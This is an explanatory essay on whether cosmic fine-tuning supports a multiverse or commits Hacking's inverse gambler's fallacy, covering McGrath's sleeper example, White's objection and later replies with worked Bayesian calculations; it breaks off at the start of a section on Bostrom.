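# McGrath's reply to Hacking: does fine-tuning support many universes, or is that the inverse gambler's fallacy?

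## Fine-tuning, many universes and Hacking's gambler

Fine-tuning is the claim that life would have been impossible if certain physical constants or the conditions at the start of the universe had been slightly different. Some physicists and philosophers take it as evidence for a multiverse, meaning very many universes that exist at once or one after another and whose constants vary at random. The philosopher Ian Hacking attacked one version of that inference in the journal *Mind* in 1987. He compared it to the reasoning of a gambler who sees a double six and concludes that the dice have been rolling all evening, and he called the mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy. P. J. McGrath replied in the same journal a year later, and philosophers still disagree about whether the comparison holds.

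The speed at which the early universe expanded is one example of fine-tuning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* (2002) that, in the classical big bang model, a slightly higher speed would have driven matter apart too fast for galaxies to form, leaving only an ever-thinner hydrogen gas. At a slightly lower speed, the universe would have collapsed soon after the big bang, perhaps before any part of it had cooled below 10,000 degrees. Life seems impossible in either case. Physicists make similar claims about other quantities, including the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's and the strengths of the forces.

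These claims are empirical and could turn out to be false. By Bostrom's count, the physics of the time had twenty or so free parameters, which physicists have to measure because theory doesn't fix them, and a better theory might have fewer. Also, even if a small change would have ruled out life, it doesn't follow that a universe fit for life was improbable. That conclusion requires some way of assigning probabilities to the constants. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, acknowledge a controversy about how to do this and follow the physicists who do it anyway. Hacking and his critics argue about what would follow if fine-tuning were real and improbable, so their dispute doesn't depend on settling either point.

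The multiverse argument relies on the fact that an unlikely outcome becomes likely over enough trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a random process yields a universe fit for life one time in a million. A million runs then have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such universe, and ten million runs make it all but certain. Universes unfit for life contain no observers, so all observers in such a multiverse would find themselves in a universe fit for life. That universe would look carefully adjusted to them, even though it was only one result of a great many random trials. The main rival explanation is design, by God or by some other agency that favoured life.

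### Evidence and selection effects

A multiverse might account for fine-tuning, if there were one, without fine-tuning being any reason to believe in it. To settle whether it is a reason, one has to compare probabilities. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if the evidence is more probable supposing the hypothesis true than supposing it false. The ratio of the two probabilities is the Bayes factor, and it measures how strong the support is:

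odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

If someone puts the odds of rain at 1 to 4, and then sees a kind of sky that is five times as probable before rain as before a dry day, the odds become 5 to 4. The multiplier, here 5, is called the Bayes factor. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it doesn't help answer the question, however striking it is. In the cosmological case, nobody held the starting odds at some earlier date, since nobody was ever in doubt about whether life exists. Isaacs and colleagues explain that these odds are an idealisation. They belong to a state of having no opinion on such matters, which no actual thinker has ever been in.

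How we get evidence can change the Bayes factor. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined an ichthyologist who casts a net, finds nothing in it shorter than two inches, and announces that no sea creature is shorter than that. When an onlooker objects that the net cannot catch anything smaller, the ichthyologist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish" (quoted in a University of St Andrews collection of Eddington's remarks). Eddington was making a point about the limits of physical knowledge, and Bostrom adapts the example in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* to make one about inference. Suppose we catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net takes fish of every size, the catch is good evidence that the pond holds few small ones. But if small fish slip through the mesh, the catch is no evidence either way, because it would consist of long fish however many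 small ones the pond held.

An observation selection effect is a limit on which outcomes anyone can observe, arising from how the observation comes about. Bostrom is chiefly interested in the limit that comes from the need for an observer. As with the net, this limit can take support away from a conclusion. For example, it weakens the support that intelligent life on Earth gives to the conclusion that such life arises on most planets like Earth. Any beings who ask the question come from a planet where intelligent life arose, so they would make the same observation even if such planets were extremely rare, so long as there was at least one. Defenders of the multiverse argument want to use the selection effect to add support instead, by turning fine-tuning into evidence for other universes.

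### The gambler and the double six

Hacking's gambler walks into a room just before a roll of two dice. An onlooker, whom Hacking calls the kibitzer, asks whether this is the first roll of the night or whether there have been many already. The gambler asks to see the result before betting on the answer, and the kibitzer agrees for a small fee. The dice show a double six, and the gambler says, "I think there have been quite a few rolls."

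Paying to see the roll gave the gambler no evidence about how many rolls came before it. Suppose the gambler began with even odds that this was the first roll or the hundredth. Fair dice have a 1/36 chance of landing on a double six on any roll, so the probability of what the gambler saw is 1/36 on both hypotheses. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the odds stay even. A double six is rare, but it could have changed the odds only if it were more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. A two and a five would have been just as uninformative.

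A long evening of dice does make a double six more likely at some point. Over a hundred rolls the chance of at least one is 1 − (35/36)^100, or about 94 per cent. Had the gambler learned only that somebody threw a double six that night, this would have been good evidence of a long game:

| What the gambler learns | Probability if there was one roll | Probability if there were 100 | Bayes factor for 100 rolls |
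|---|---|---|---|
| This roll is a double six | 1/36 | 1/36 | 1 |
| Some roll tonight was a double six | 1/36 | about 0.94 | about 34 |

The gambler knows both facts, since the first entails the second, but they lead to different answers. To choose between them, Hacking requires that the fact to be explained be "the most specific version of what is known". He defends this rule with the example of John, a strong swimmer who drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane is raging in the Gulf of Mexico. It follows that John drowned either in Lake Ontario or in the Gulf, and the hurricane would be an excellent explanation of why a strong swimmer drowned in one of those two places. But nobody should conclude that the hurricane killed him, because the either-or statement leaves out that he drowned in Lake Ontario, which makes the hurricane irrelevant. "Some roll tonight was a double six" is also an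 either-or statement (this roll, or the one before it, or the one before that), and it leaves out which roll the gambler saw.

Isaacs and colleagues, who reject Hacking's conclusion about universes, accept that specific evidence can cancel the force of the general evidence it entails. But the rule only identifies which fact to test. The Bayes factor was 1 because of a further premise, that the dice land on a double six one time in 36 whatever came before. Applying the argument to cosmology requires a matching premise about our universe, and Isaacs and colleagues call Hacking's confidence in that premise "premature".

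People do reason like the gambler. The psychologists Oppenheimer and Monin (2009), in *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, asked 108 Stanford undergraduates to imagine walking into a room and seeing a man flip a coin five times. Some read that all five flips came up heads, others that there were three heads and two tails. The first group guessed that he had flipped the coin an average of 16.2 times before they came in, and the second group guessed 8.7. In another study, 80 students imagined seeing a man roll dice in a casino. On average, they guessed 34.2 earlier rolls if they saw three sixes on three dice, 10.6 if they saw two sixes on two dice, and 3.2 if they saw two sixes and a three. The last result is half as probable as two sixes on two dice, yet it drew lower guesses, so the guesses followed how odd the roll looked rather than how improbable it was. When 28 people at Princeton answered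 for both a triple six and an ordinary-looking roll, their guesses averaged 20.4 and 12.7, although half of them gave the same number for both.

A final study used fifteen stories from everyday life, and people again gave higher estimates overall for the rarer endings. They guessed, on average, that a man who caught a very large fish had been fishing 22.5 times before, against 5.6 for a man who caught only tiddlers. This study is harder to interpret because, outside the casino, an outcome can be evidence of how many earlier occasions there were. For example, people guessed that a man who fell ill from undercooked meat had eaten it 0.46 times before, on average, against 26.4 for a man who stayed well, which may be sensible.

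Oppenheimer and Monin point out that they tested something weaker than Hacking's fallacy. Their participants assumed there had been earlier trials and estimated how many, while Hacking's gambler infers that earlier trials took place. Oppenheimer and Monin suggest that people confuse the chance of an event happening at some point in a sequence with its chance of happening at a particular point. If so, the multiverse argument might appeal to people partly because of the same confusion, but it could still be a good argument.

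### Wheeler's universes and Carter's

Hacking criticised a popular reply to the argument from design. *Is Our Universe a Mere Fluke?* (van Brakel, 1988) summarises the reply, which grants that chance would hardly ever produce an orderly universe in a single attempt, but supposes that there were endlessly many attempts and concludes that chance is enough to explain the order we see. The American physicist John Wheeler had described a cosmology that would supply the attempts, in which universes follow one another without end. Each begins in a big bang, collapses in a big crunch and bounces into the next, and every bounce resets the constants at random.

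Each universe in Wheeler's sequence corresponds to a roll of the dice, and on Hacking's reading each is independent of the ones before it. Our universe therefore had the same small chance of being fit for life whether it came first or billionth. We know that this universe is fit for life, and under Hacking's rule we may not replace that fact with the weaker one that some universe or other is. The Bayes factor is then 1 again, and fine-tuning gives no reason to believe in earlier universes.

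Hacking thought one kind of multiverse explanation avoids the inverse gambler's fallacy. He attributed to the cosmologist Brandon Carter the view that all possible big bang universes exist. If they do, Hacking argued, ours must exist because it is possible, and it is orderly because we could not have lived in or observed any other kind. "Everything in this reasoning is deductive", he wrote, whereas in Wheeler's sequence a universe like ours arises only by chance.

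Bostrom suspects that Hacking is alone in thinking that the anthropic explanation succeeds for Carter's universes and fails for Wheeler's. The only relevant difference Bostrom can find is that a universe like ours follows with certainty from Carter's view and only with some probability from Wheeler's. But if each of Wheeler's cycles has a fixed chance p of producing a universe like ours, then k cycles produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows and equals 1 for an endless sequence. It would be strange if an explanation worked perfectly at certainty and failed completely just short of it. Bostrom concludes that Wheeler's universes should be treated like Carter's, and that both explain what we see.

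Roger White, who revived Hacking's charge in 2000, rejects the exemption. The philosopher Philip Goff, in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, credits White with extending the charge from Wheeler's oscillating universe to multiverses of every kind. White imagines n equally probable configurations for a universe, only one of which permits life. Our universe then had a 1/n chance of permitting life, "regardless of how many other universes there are". If all possible universes exist, some universe certainly permits life, but it does not follow that this one does, so Hacking's own rule of specificity counts against the multiverse he exempted.

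Van Brakel also denied that the two models differ in logic. He imagined a deity called Kwoth who makes universes by drawing coloured beads from an urn. Kwoth can draw one series after another, as in Wheeler's sequence of universes, or draw many series at once with many hands and urns, and the statistics are the same. The story shows that it doesn't matter whether universes exist in succession or together. But it does not quite answer Hacking, because his Carter universes exist simply because they are possible, without any draw.

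Hacking's exemption of Carter fails because it needs "our universe" to mean one thing for Carter and another for Wheeler, an objection that Bostrom and White could both accept. Hacking's deduction from Carter's view works if "our universe" means a universe of a certain description. But then we are only trying to explain that a universe of that description exists, and a long enough Wheeler sequence makes this probable too, so the charge against Wheeler fails. If "our universe" means this particular one, which might have had other constants, the charge against Wheeler may stand, but the deduction from Carter's view is invalid.

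Hacking also treats the two cases unevenly in another respect. He defends Carter by appealing to a selection effect, that "the only universes that we could observe are orderly ones", but the gambler would have seen the roll whatever it was. John Leslie, Whitaker and McGrath noticed this independently in their 1988 replies to Hacking, and McGrath changed the dice case so that only a double six could be seen.

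## McGrath's reply: the sleeper woken by a double six

In *The inverse gambler's fallacy and cosmology* (*Mind*, 1988), McGrath does not dispute Hacking's verdict on the gambler. McGrath objects only to the comparison with cosmology, because it leaves out the fact that nobody could have seen a universe unfit for life.

McGrath added this selection effect to the dice game by imagining someone who sleeps through the rolling and wakes only if there is a double six. In one version the rolls come one after another, like universes in a sequence, and in the other many players roll at once, like universes existing side by side. Later writers often call the sleeper Jane, a name from White's adaptation, and sometimes mix the two versions. For instance, Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, has the players roll simultaneously but keeps the condition that Jane will wake when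 there is a double six "and not before", which fits a sequence of rolls better.

### Rolls in sequence

The sleeper arranges for someone to wake her at the first double six, then takes a nap at the start of a dice session. She wakes, sees a double six, and infers that there have probably been several rolls. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, retells the story with either one roll or up to a million. If there is only one roll, her chance of waking is 1/36. If there are up to a million, a double six is almost certain to wake her. The Bayes factor for the long session is therefore about 36, so if she began with even odds, she should now be about 97 per cent confident that the session is the long one.

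Hacking's gambler was going to see a roll in any case, but the sleeper might have slept through the whole session. She was much more likely to do so if the session was short, so her waking is evidence that it was long.

Hacking's rule about using the most specific evidence seems to threaten this inference too, since the sleeper knows that *this* roll was a double six. Bradley replies that Hacking misdiagnosed the gambler's mistake, which lies in ignoring how the roll came to be observed. An example with an urn shows the difference. A fair coin decides whether the urn holds one ball or two, and further tosses decide whether each ball is big or small. A small ball then comes out:

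- If the urn has a hole that only small balls fit through, a small ball will come out whenever there is one inside. The chance of that is 1/2 with one ball and 3/4 with two, so the probability that the urn held two balls rises from 50 to 60 per cent.
- If the hole lets any ball through and one comes out at random, the chance that it is small is 1/2 either way, and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

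The ball looks the same in both cases. Bradley calls the first procedure biased and the second random, and argues that total evidence has to include which procedure was used. The gambler saw a roll picked without regard to its result, while the sleeper could have seen only a double six.

This also explains how evidence about one particular roll can favour a long session. The roll that woke the sleeper might have been the fiftieth, and a fiftieth roll happens only in a long session. So a long session makes it more likely that this roll happened, although it doesn't make the dice more likely to land double six when rolled. Once the roll came up double six, the arrangement ensured that she would see it.

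The inference depends on her not knowing the roll's place in the sequence. If somebody tells her as she wakes that it was the first roll, her confidence in the long session falls from 97 per cent back to 50, because the first roll of any session has a 1/36 chance of being a double six, however many rolls are planned. If she learns instead that it was a later roll, she can rule out the one-roll session. Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, takes a cosmological parallel from Bradley: discovering that our universe was the first in a sequence of uncertain length could have cancelled the support for a long sequence, but we have made no such discovery.

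### The figure of twenty-five

According to White, McGrath also said that the sleeper may infer at least twenty-five rolls. The number comes from the chance of getting no double six in 24 rolls, which is (35/36)^24, or about 0.51. So if someone keeps rolling until a double six appears, the first one is slightly more likely than not to come on the twenty-fifth roll or later.

White objects that this holds only if a double six was almost sure to come eventually. The sleeper may have had no reason to expect that. Suppose she began 99 per cent confident that the players planned a single roll, and gave 1 per cent to a plan of up to 1,000 rolls, stopping at the first double six. Under the long plan she is practically certain to wake, so on waking she should reason as follows:

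P(long plan, given that she woke) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/36) ≈ 0.27

Even under the long plan, the chance that the double six took 25 or more rolls is only 51 per cent. The probability that there were that many rolls is therefore 0.27 × 0.51, or about 14 per cent. The first roll is much more likely to have woken her, with a probability of about 74 per cent.

Waking still gave her evidence of a long session. Before she fell asleep, the probability of at least 25 rolls was only about half a per cent, and waking raised it roughly 27-fold, to 14 per cent. But that is far too low for her to conclude that there were at least 25 rolls. To make that more likely than not, she would have needed to start out about 62 per cent confident of the long plan. If the alternative had been a session of 24 rolls instead of one, she would have needed to start at about 97 per cent, because a 24-roll session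 would also have given her a good chance of waking.

If the sleeper knew from the start that the players would go on until they rolled a double six, McGrath's figure would be right, but waking would tell her nothing new because she was certain to wake. She could have predicted before her nap that the wait would probably last at least 25 rolls. White similarly points out that a long sequence of universes would make it probable that many came before ours, without any appeal to fine-tuning. Anyone who assumes such a sequence to calculate the number of past universes has already assumed most of what fine-tuning was supposed to support.

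### Many players at once

In the other version, an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once, at the same time, and any double six wakes the sleeper. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that there is one player or that there are 25. With one player her chance of waking is 1/36, or about 0.028. With 25 it is 1 − (35/36)^25, or about 0.506. The Bayes factor is about 18, so on waking she should be about 95 per cent confident that there were 25 players.

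The same calculation works for other numbers of players, each compared with a single player at even starting odds:

| Number of players | Chance that she wakes | Bayes factor against one player | Probability after waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.055 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.246 | 8.8 | 90% |
| 25 | 0.506 | 18.2 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.940 | 33.8 | 97% |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 36 | 97% |

The Bayes factor against there being only one player can't exceed 36, however many players there are, because the chance of waking is 1/36 with one player and at most 1 with more. So waking is good evidence against there being only one player, but hardly any evidence about whether there were a hundred or a thousand, since it favours a thousand by a factor of only 1.06.

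If universes work like players, the maximum Bayes factor is one divided by the chance that a single universe is fit for life. With an illustrative chance of one in a million, the Bayes factor over a single universe would be about 632,000 for a million universes and almost a million for ten million universes. So more extreme fine-tuning could provide much stronger evidence against a single universe. But it would be only weak evidence about how many universes there are, once there are enough to make life somewhere very likely. In this example, the evidence would favour ten million universes over one million by a factor of only about 1.6.

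White's correction of the figure of 25 doesn't affect this version, because a double six doesn't stop anyone else from rolling, and the number of rolls therefore equals the number of players. The starting odds still matter. If the sleeper had initially given 25 players a 1 per cent chance and one player a 99 per cent chance, waking would raise the probability of 25 players to about 16 per cent.

### If we could not have seen anything else

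McGrath's reply relies on the fact that we could only have observed a universe fit for life. According to Bradley, the philosopher Elliott Sober uses the same fact to argue that finding the right constants for life is not evidence for anything, since we couldn't have found the wrong ones. Sober also accepts that surviving a firing squad gives a prisoner no evidence that the squad meant to miss.

McGrath's sleeper is a counterexample to the general principle. She could only have woken to a double six, but she might not have woken at all, so waking is informative. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has a similar example, which Bostrom retells in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, and someone will kill you before you can notice unless it is the shortest. You survive, holding the shortest straw. Van Inwagen says you should conclude that somebody rigged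 the draw in your favour, even though you could never have observed losing. Critics of the example add that this conclusion also depends on how plausible a rigged draw was to begin with.

To apply this reasoning to ourselves, we need the same idealised starting odds as before, which treat our existence as something that might not have happened. Bradley openly makes this assumption and asks readers to suspend their belief that they exist. Rejecting the assumption would block McGrath's reply, but it would also stop fine-tuning from being evidence for design, so design would gain no advantage over the multiverse.

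### Leslie, Whitaker and the gambler outside the room

Whitaker's *On Hacking's Criticism of the Wheeler Anthropic Principle* (1988) made the same criticism in *Mind* just before McGrath's paper. Hacking's story can also include the selection effect without a sleeper. In Bostrom's version, the gambler has to wait outside the room until someone rolls a double six. A gambler who knows this rule and then enters and sees a double six has some reason to think there have been many rolls. Bostrom names no source for this story, but Schell credits it to Leslie's 1988 reply.

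The probabilities are the same as in McGrath's sequence of rolls. Bostrom adds that the rule provides "a kind of explanation" of why the gambler sees a double six: there were many rolls, and only a double six would open the door. This doesn't explain why those particular dice landed as they did, but the inference doesn't require that. Bostrom concludes that Hacking's example, once corrected, supports the argument from Wheeler's universes that Hacking meant it to refute.

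But the waiting gambler is a slightly worse model of our situation than the sleeper. The gambler outside the door knows that no double six has come up yet, and could use a watch to estimate the number of rolls. The sleeper notices nothing until she wakes, just as nobody was waiting for a universe fit for life.

Another version uses a photograph taken in a casino. Suppose you receive a picture of a double six from last night's play. If the photographer takes pictures only of double sixes, and always sends you one if any were rolled, the picture is evidence that there were many rolls. If the photographer took a single picture at a time fixed in advance, you are in the same position as Hacking's gambler, and the picture is not evidence about how many rolls there were.

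In all the versions that support the inference, the observer would have seen a double six if any roll had produced one. Schell reports that White accepts the inference in the waiting gambler's case for this reason, but White denies that we are in a similar position, because a different universe could have been fit for life without our existing to see it.

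## White's objection: many sleepers, each with her own dice roller

White made this objection to McGrath in *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes* (2000). He argues that our evidence concerns our own universe in particular, and that other universes would not have given us a better chance of existing.

### Our universe and some universe

White calls our universe α (alpha). The name picks out this particular universe, whatever constants it might have had, and White uses it to separate two statements:

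- E: α permits life.
- E': some universe permits life.

Suppose, as before, that only one of n equally probable configurations permits life, and that universes are independent. All k universes then fail to permit life with probability (1 − 1/n)^k, so:

P(E', given k universes) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

P(E, given k universes) = 1/n

Adding universes raises the probability of E' but doesn't change the probability of E. If n were 36, E' would favour 25 universes over one by a factor of about 18, as waking did with McGrath's 25 players, but the Bayes factor for E would be 1.

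We know both statements. White chooses E because of the total evidence requirement, which is essentially Hacking's rule about using the most specific evidence. Suppose White feels sick, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that *someone* in the room feels sick, but it wouldn't make White any more likely to feel sick. White's sickness is therefore no reason to think that Adam was drinking, because we know that White is the one who feels sick.

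Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, argues that this rule would also block good inferences. McGrath's sleeper can give the player whose roll woke her a name, such as Asha. Asha had a 1/36 chance of a double six however many people were playing, so the specific evidence "Asha rolled a double six" seems to be no evidence about the number of players. Similarly, suppose you net one fish from a lake, see that it is large, and name it Asha. Your chance of catching that fish doesn't depend on the size of the others, but a large catch is surely evidence that most of the fish are large.

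Epstein would replace the rule with a predesignation requirement, under which we should describe an outcome only in terms available before we observed it. Before the catch you could think about large fish, but not about Asha. Similarly, nobody could single out α, or us, before α existed. Epstein therefore describes our evidence as "someone observes that some universe permits life", which a multiverse does make more probable.

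Draper (2020), in *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence*, replies that Epstein's counterexamples fail on at least one natural reading of the requirement. In the sleeper's case, it is easy to see what the named description leaves out. Suppose the organisers recruit either one player or 25 from a large pool, and if several players roll double sixes, they pick one of them at random to wake the sleeper. The total evidence about Asha then has three parts:

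| What the sleeper knows about Asha | Bayes factor for 25 players against one |
|---|---|
| Asha was playing | 25 |
| Asha rolled a double six | 1 |
| Asha, and not another player with a double six, woke her | about 0.73 |
| All of this together | about 18 |

The specific evidence leads to the same result as the unnamed double six in McGrath's case, provided that the sleeper uses all of it, including the fact that Asha was playing at all. This raises the question of whether the existence of α also counts as evidence in White's argument.

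### A partner for each sleeper

White changes McGrath's story by giving every sleeper her own partner. Jane knows that she is one of an unknown number of sleepers, and that each partner will roll a pair of dice once. A partner who rolls a double six wakes their own sleeper and nobody else. Jane wakes and infers that there were several sleepers.

This time the inference is wrong. With 25 sleepers there is a 51 per cent chance that somebody wakes, but Jane's own chance is 1/36, the same as if there were no other sleepers. Epstein, who accepts White's verdict here, imagines Jane the night before, trying to take comfort in the other sleepers even though their dice can't affect whether she wakes. The predesignation requirement leads to the same verdict, because Jane could identify herself and her partner before anyone rolled.

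White explains the difference between the two stories with two selection effects. The mere selection effect is that if we exist, some universe permits life. The converse selection effect is that if some universe permits life, we exist. McGrath's sleeper wakes if and only if there is a double six, so both effects hold for her. In White's story, another sleeper's partner might roll the only double six, so the converse effect fails.

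A defender of the multiverse doesn't need the converse effect to hold literally. Bradley states it in terms of probability, saying that we are more likely to exist if there are other universes than if α is the only one. Suppose that each double six by another partner gave Jane a 1 per cent chance of waking. With 25 sleepers, her overall chance of waking would rise from 2.8 to 3.4 per cent, and waking would favour 25 sleepers over one by a factor of 1.23. For White's objection to work, other universes must therefore add nothing to our chance of existing. It isn't enough that a universe could permit life without containing us.

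White gives two reasons to think that other universes don't make our existence more likely. One is that no mechanism connects them to our existence in the way that the promise to wake the sleeper connects her to every roll. We were not "disembodied spirits waiting for a big bang" to provide us with a home. The other is that even a perfect copy of our universe would not be enough for us to exist, because the people in it, though indistinguishable from us, would be other people.

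A stronger argument would use Saul Kripke's thesis of the necessity of origins, that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. If a similar thesis held for universes, we could not have existed in any universe but our own. Bradley finds this extension implausible and notes that White doesn't endorse it.

### A bet on the number of sleepers

A betting example reveals an assumption in White's story. Suppose the organisers run 7,200 sessions, half with one sleeper and half with 25, and everyone who wakes bets at even odds that the session was large. If Jane takes part in every session, she wakes about 100 times in small sessions and 100 times in large ones, so she breaks even, as White would predict.

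Now suppose the organisers recruit new sleepers for every session. About 100 people wake in the small sessions and 2,500 in the large ones, so about 25 out of every 26 bets win. This happens because large sessions have more places, so most participants are in them. The dice are not responsible, since people who slept through would have won just as often with the same bet.

Jane has a place in every session, large or small, so she learns nothing from having one. White's argument applies to us if our universe, like Jane, would get its one roll on either hypothesis. If our universe might never have existed, we are more like the new recruits.

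Goff reports that many people have raised a related objection in conversation, which is that Jane exists before the dice are rolled, whereas we did not exist before our universe. In reply, Goff imagines a Jane who was conceived through IVF. She discovers that the doctor, during a nervous breakdown, rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg, and would go ahead only on a double six. The doctor did this just once. Jane concludes that many other doctors must have done the same with other eggs.

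This is plainly a mistake, although Jane could never have observed a failed roll. Goff had used an earlier version of the story in *Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2022) to point out that if the doctor had failed, there would have been no Jane to find out.

People often reply to Goff with a case in which a doctor may have rolled many times for the same egg. Jane could then reasonably infer many rolls. But Goff points out that this case corresponds to our universe having many attempts at the right constants, whereas the multiverse argument is supposed to show that there are many universes.

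The IVF story shows that White's verdict doesn't depend on a sleeper who exists in advance. However, the egg now plays the same role, since it exists and a doctor is about to roll for it whether or not other doctors are rolling too. That is a natural assumption about eggs, but White's critics question the corresponding assumption about our universe.

### Could we have existed somewhere else?

Bradley thinks that we could have existed in a different universe. Perhaps a person's existence requires a certain planet, history and culture, or the particular matter in that person's brain, or some simple property that we can't analyse further. Any of these might have occurred in another universe. The chance that any one universe would contain us would be tiny, but each additional universe would increase the chance that we exist. Even if Kripke is right that we couldn't have had different parents,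 our parents, and theirs before them, might have existed in another universe.

On White's point about copies, Bradley agrees that we can't be in two universes at once. But White can say that the people in the copy are not us only if he takes it as given that we are here. Similarly, if McGrath's sleeper can wake only once, she couldn't have woken to two rolls. Before she woke, though, a different roll might have been the one to wake her.

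Epstein objects that even if we could have existed in another universe, that possibility is not enough for Bradley's argument, which needs a positive chance, however small, that we would have. No empirically plausible hypothesis explains how these particular people would have come about there.

Bradley also argues that the multiverse gains support even if α is the only universe we could have lived in. In his example, you are one of a million people, each paired with one possible roll of the dice. If there is just one roll, only the person paired with it goes to the laboratory to sleep, but if there are a million rolls, everyone goes. You are taken to the laboratory, fall asleep, and wake to a double six. Being taken there favours a million rolls over one by a factor of a million, and the double six adds no further support. By analogy, Bradley says, our evidence for a multiverse is that α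 exists at all, not that it has the right constants.

White and Goff object that this argument would support a multiverse equally well if almost any constants permitted life, so it has little to do with fine-tuning. Goff adds that there are infinitely many possible universes, so if only finitely many are actual, the probability that α is among them is still one over infinity.

The argument from infinity is weaker than the complaint about fine-tuning. Suppose there are m equally probable candidates. If k universes are actual, α has a k/m chance of being one of them, and if only one is actual, α has a 1/m chance of being it. The Bayes factor is therefore k, however large m is. If m is infinite, both chances are zero and their ratio is undefined, which doesn't show that the Bayes factor is 1.

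Boyce, in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*, defends White by taking the existence of α as background. Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2007 that White does the same, since the question is whether fine-tuning supports a multiverse, not whether the mere existence of our universe does. Boyce argues that, given α's existence, it makes no difference whether we could have lived in another universe. If possible people are like marbles in an urn, and each inhabited universe is a draw, then given that a particular draw takes place, your chance of being the marble drawn is the same however many other draws there are. So once we assume that α exists, neither its fitness for life nor our presence in it favours a multiverse.

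This answers Boyce's question, but not the question of what we should believe overall. If McGrath's sleeper took it as background that Asha was playing, without first updating her odds on it, she would be left with only the factor of 0.73 and would wrongly conclude that there was probably one player. Boyce claims only that fine-tuning adds no evidence for many universes beyond what our universe's existence already provides. That existence could still be strong evidence for them.

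### Could our universe have had other constants?

White calculates P(E) on the assumption that α could have had different constants. The philosopher Rodney Holder rejected this assumption in 2002, arguing that α has its constants by definition, so a universe with different constants would not be α. On this view, more universes would make it more likely that some universe has exactly these constants, and so more likely that α exists.

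Goff replies that Holder confuses how we pick something out with what it has to be like. We can pick out water as the colourless liquid that falls as rain, yet water might have had another colour or never fallen as rain. We can also pick out our universe by pointing at our surroundings. In 2003, Neil Manson and Michael Thrush made the more cautious criticism that White assumes, without defending it, that α could have had other constants. Cory Juhl and Graham Oppy later argued that a multiverse gains support because it makes α's existence more likely, whether or not α's constants define it.

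Boyce has a simple answer to all of them. If α could not have had other constants, then, given that it exists, it was certain to permit life, so the Bayes factor is again 1. But this answer is a problem for anyone who wants to use White's objection to help the argument for design, because if α was certain to permit life, the fact that it does can't support design either.

Goff tries to settle the matter by looking at a multiverse that physicists take seriously. According to the theory of eternal inflation, space as a whole keeps expanding very rapidly forever, but the rapid expansion ends in some regions, and each of these becomes a "bubble universe" like ours. String theory, in which the basic constituents of matter are tiny strings, allows around 10^500 shapes for the hidden dimensions in which the strings vibrate. The shape in a region determines its constants. If random processes give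 different regions different shapes, the constants vary across the multiverse.

Goff argues that in such a multiverse, the natural view is that our universe is the region of space that stopped inflating to form it. That region could have received a different shape and become a universe without life, and what happened in other regions did not affect its chances of having life. If the constants alone defined a universe, two bubbles in different places with the same physics would be the same universe, which is absurd. Defining a universe by both its place and its constants would make the region and the universe it turns into two separate things, and Goff sees no reason to believe that except to escape White's objection.

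This gives supporters of this particular multiverse a good reason not to follow Holder. But it doesn't settle whether our region was bound to exist, so it doesn't affect Bradley's argument about the existence of α.

Some other multiverses violate White's rule of independence. In a theory by the physicist Lee Smolin, black holes produce new universes whose constants resemble those of their parents. The constants that permit life overlap with those that produce many black holes, so learning that a universe permits life would make it more likely that there are others. Boyce accepts this, but notes that the support comes from the link between life and black holes. White objects only to the argument that relies on random variation and a selection effect alone.

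### Other planets and divided opinion

Two recent papers by the philosopher Bradford Saad reply to the argument that White and Goff share. One of them, *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse* (2025), builds on a comparison by Manson and Thrush. The existence of very many planets seems to explain why Earth is fit for life, and nobody complains that it fails to explain why *this* planet is. Saad argues that if the many planets did not explain Earth's fitness for life, our discovery of both would be a remarkable and misleading coincidence. The explanation by many universes has the same form, so the success of the planetary explanation is evidence for it.

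But astronomers found other planets by observing them, not by inferring them from Earth's fitness for life. White can accept that knowing about many planets removes the puzzle about Earth. According to Goff, White likewise says that fine-tuning would no longer be a good argument for design if we had independent evidence of a suitable multiverse. So the planets don't show that fitness for life is itself evidence of more planets or universes.

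Saad's other argument, in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist*, is that because philosophers disagree, we should not be certain White is right, and even a little doubt lets fine-tuning support a multiverse. In Saad's model, one fair coin determines whether there are one or two dice rollers. Another determines whether you wake only if your own roller gets a double six, as in White's story, or if any roller does, as in McGrath's. The chance that there is one roller and you wake is about 1.4 per cent, and the chance that there are two and you wake is about 2.1 per cent. So when you wake, you should be about 60 per cent confident that there were two.

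In the earlier example, where a universe has a one in a million chance of permitting life, McGrath's reasoning favours a million universes over one by a factor of about 632,000. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that White's story is the right model would still have to multiply the odds on a million universes by about 6,300.

However, waking in Saad's model is also evidence about the second coin, raising the probability that you were in McGrath's story from 50 to about 60 per cent. If our situation were the same, the existence of life would be evidence that McGrath was right and White was wrong. That makes sense if they disagree about how we came to exist, but much less if they disagree about which rule of reasoning is correct. Saad acknowledges that the model is too simple and develops a more elaborate one, which leads to the same conclusion.

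## Bostrom's defence and later rules for evidence about oneself

Bostrom answered White in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. He first argues that White singles out our universe for no good reason, and then models how we come to know about it.

### If another universe had been the lucky one

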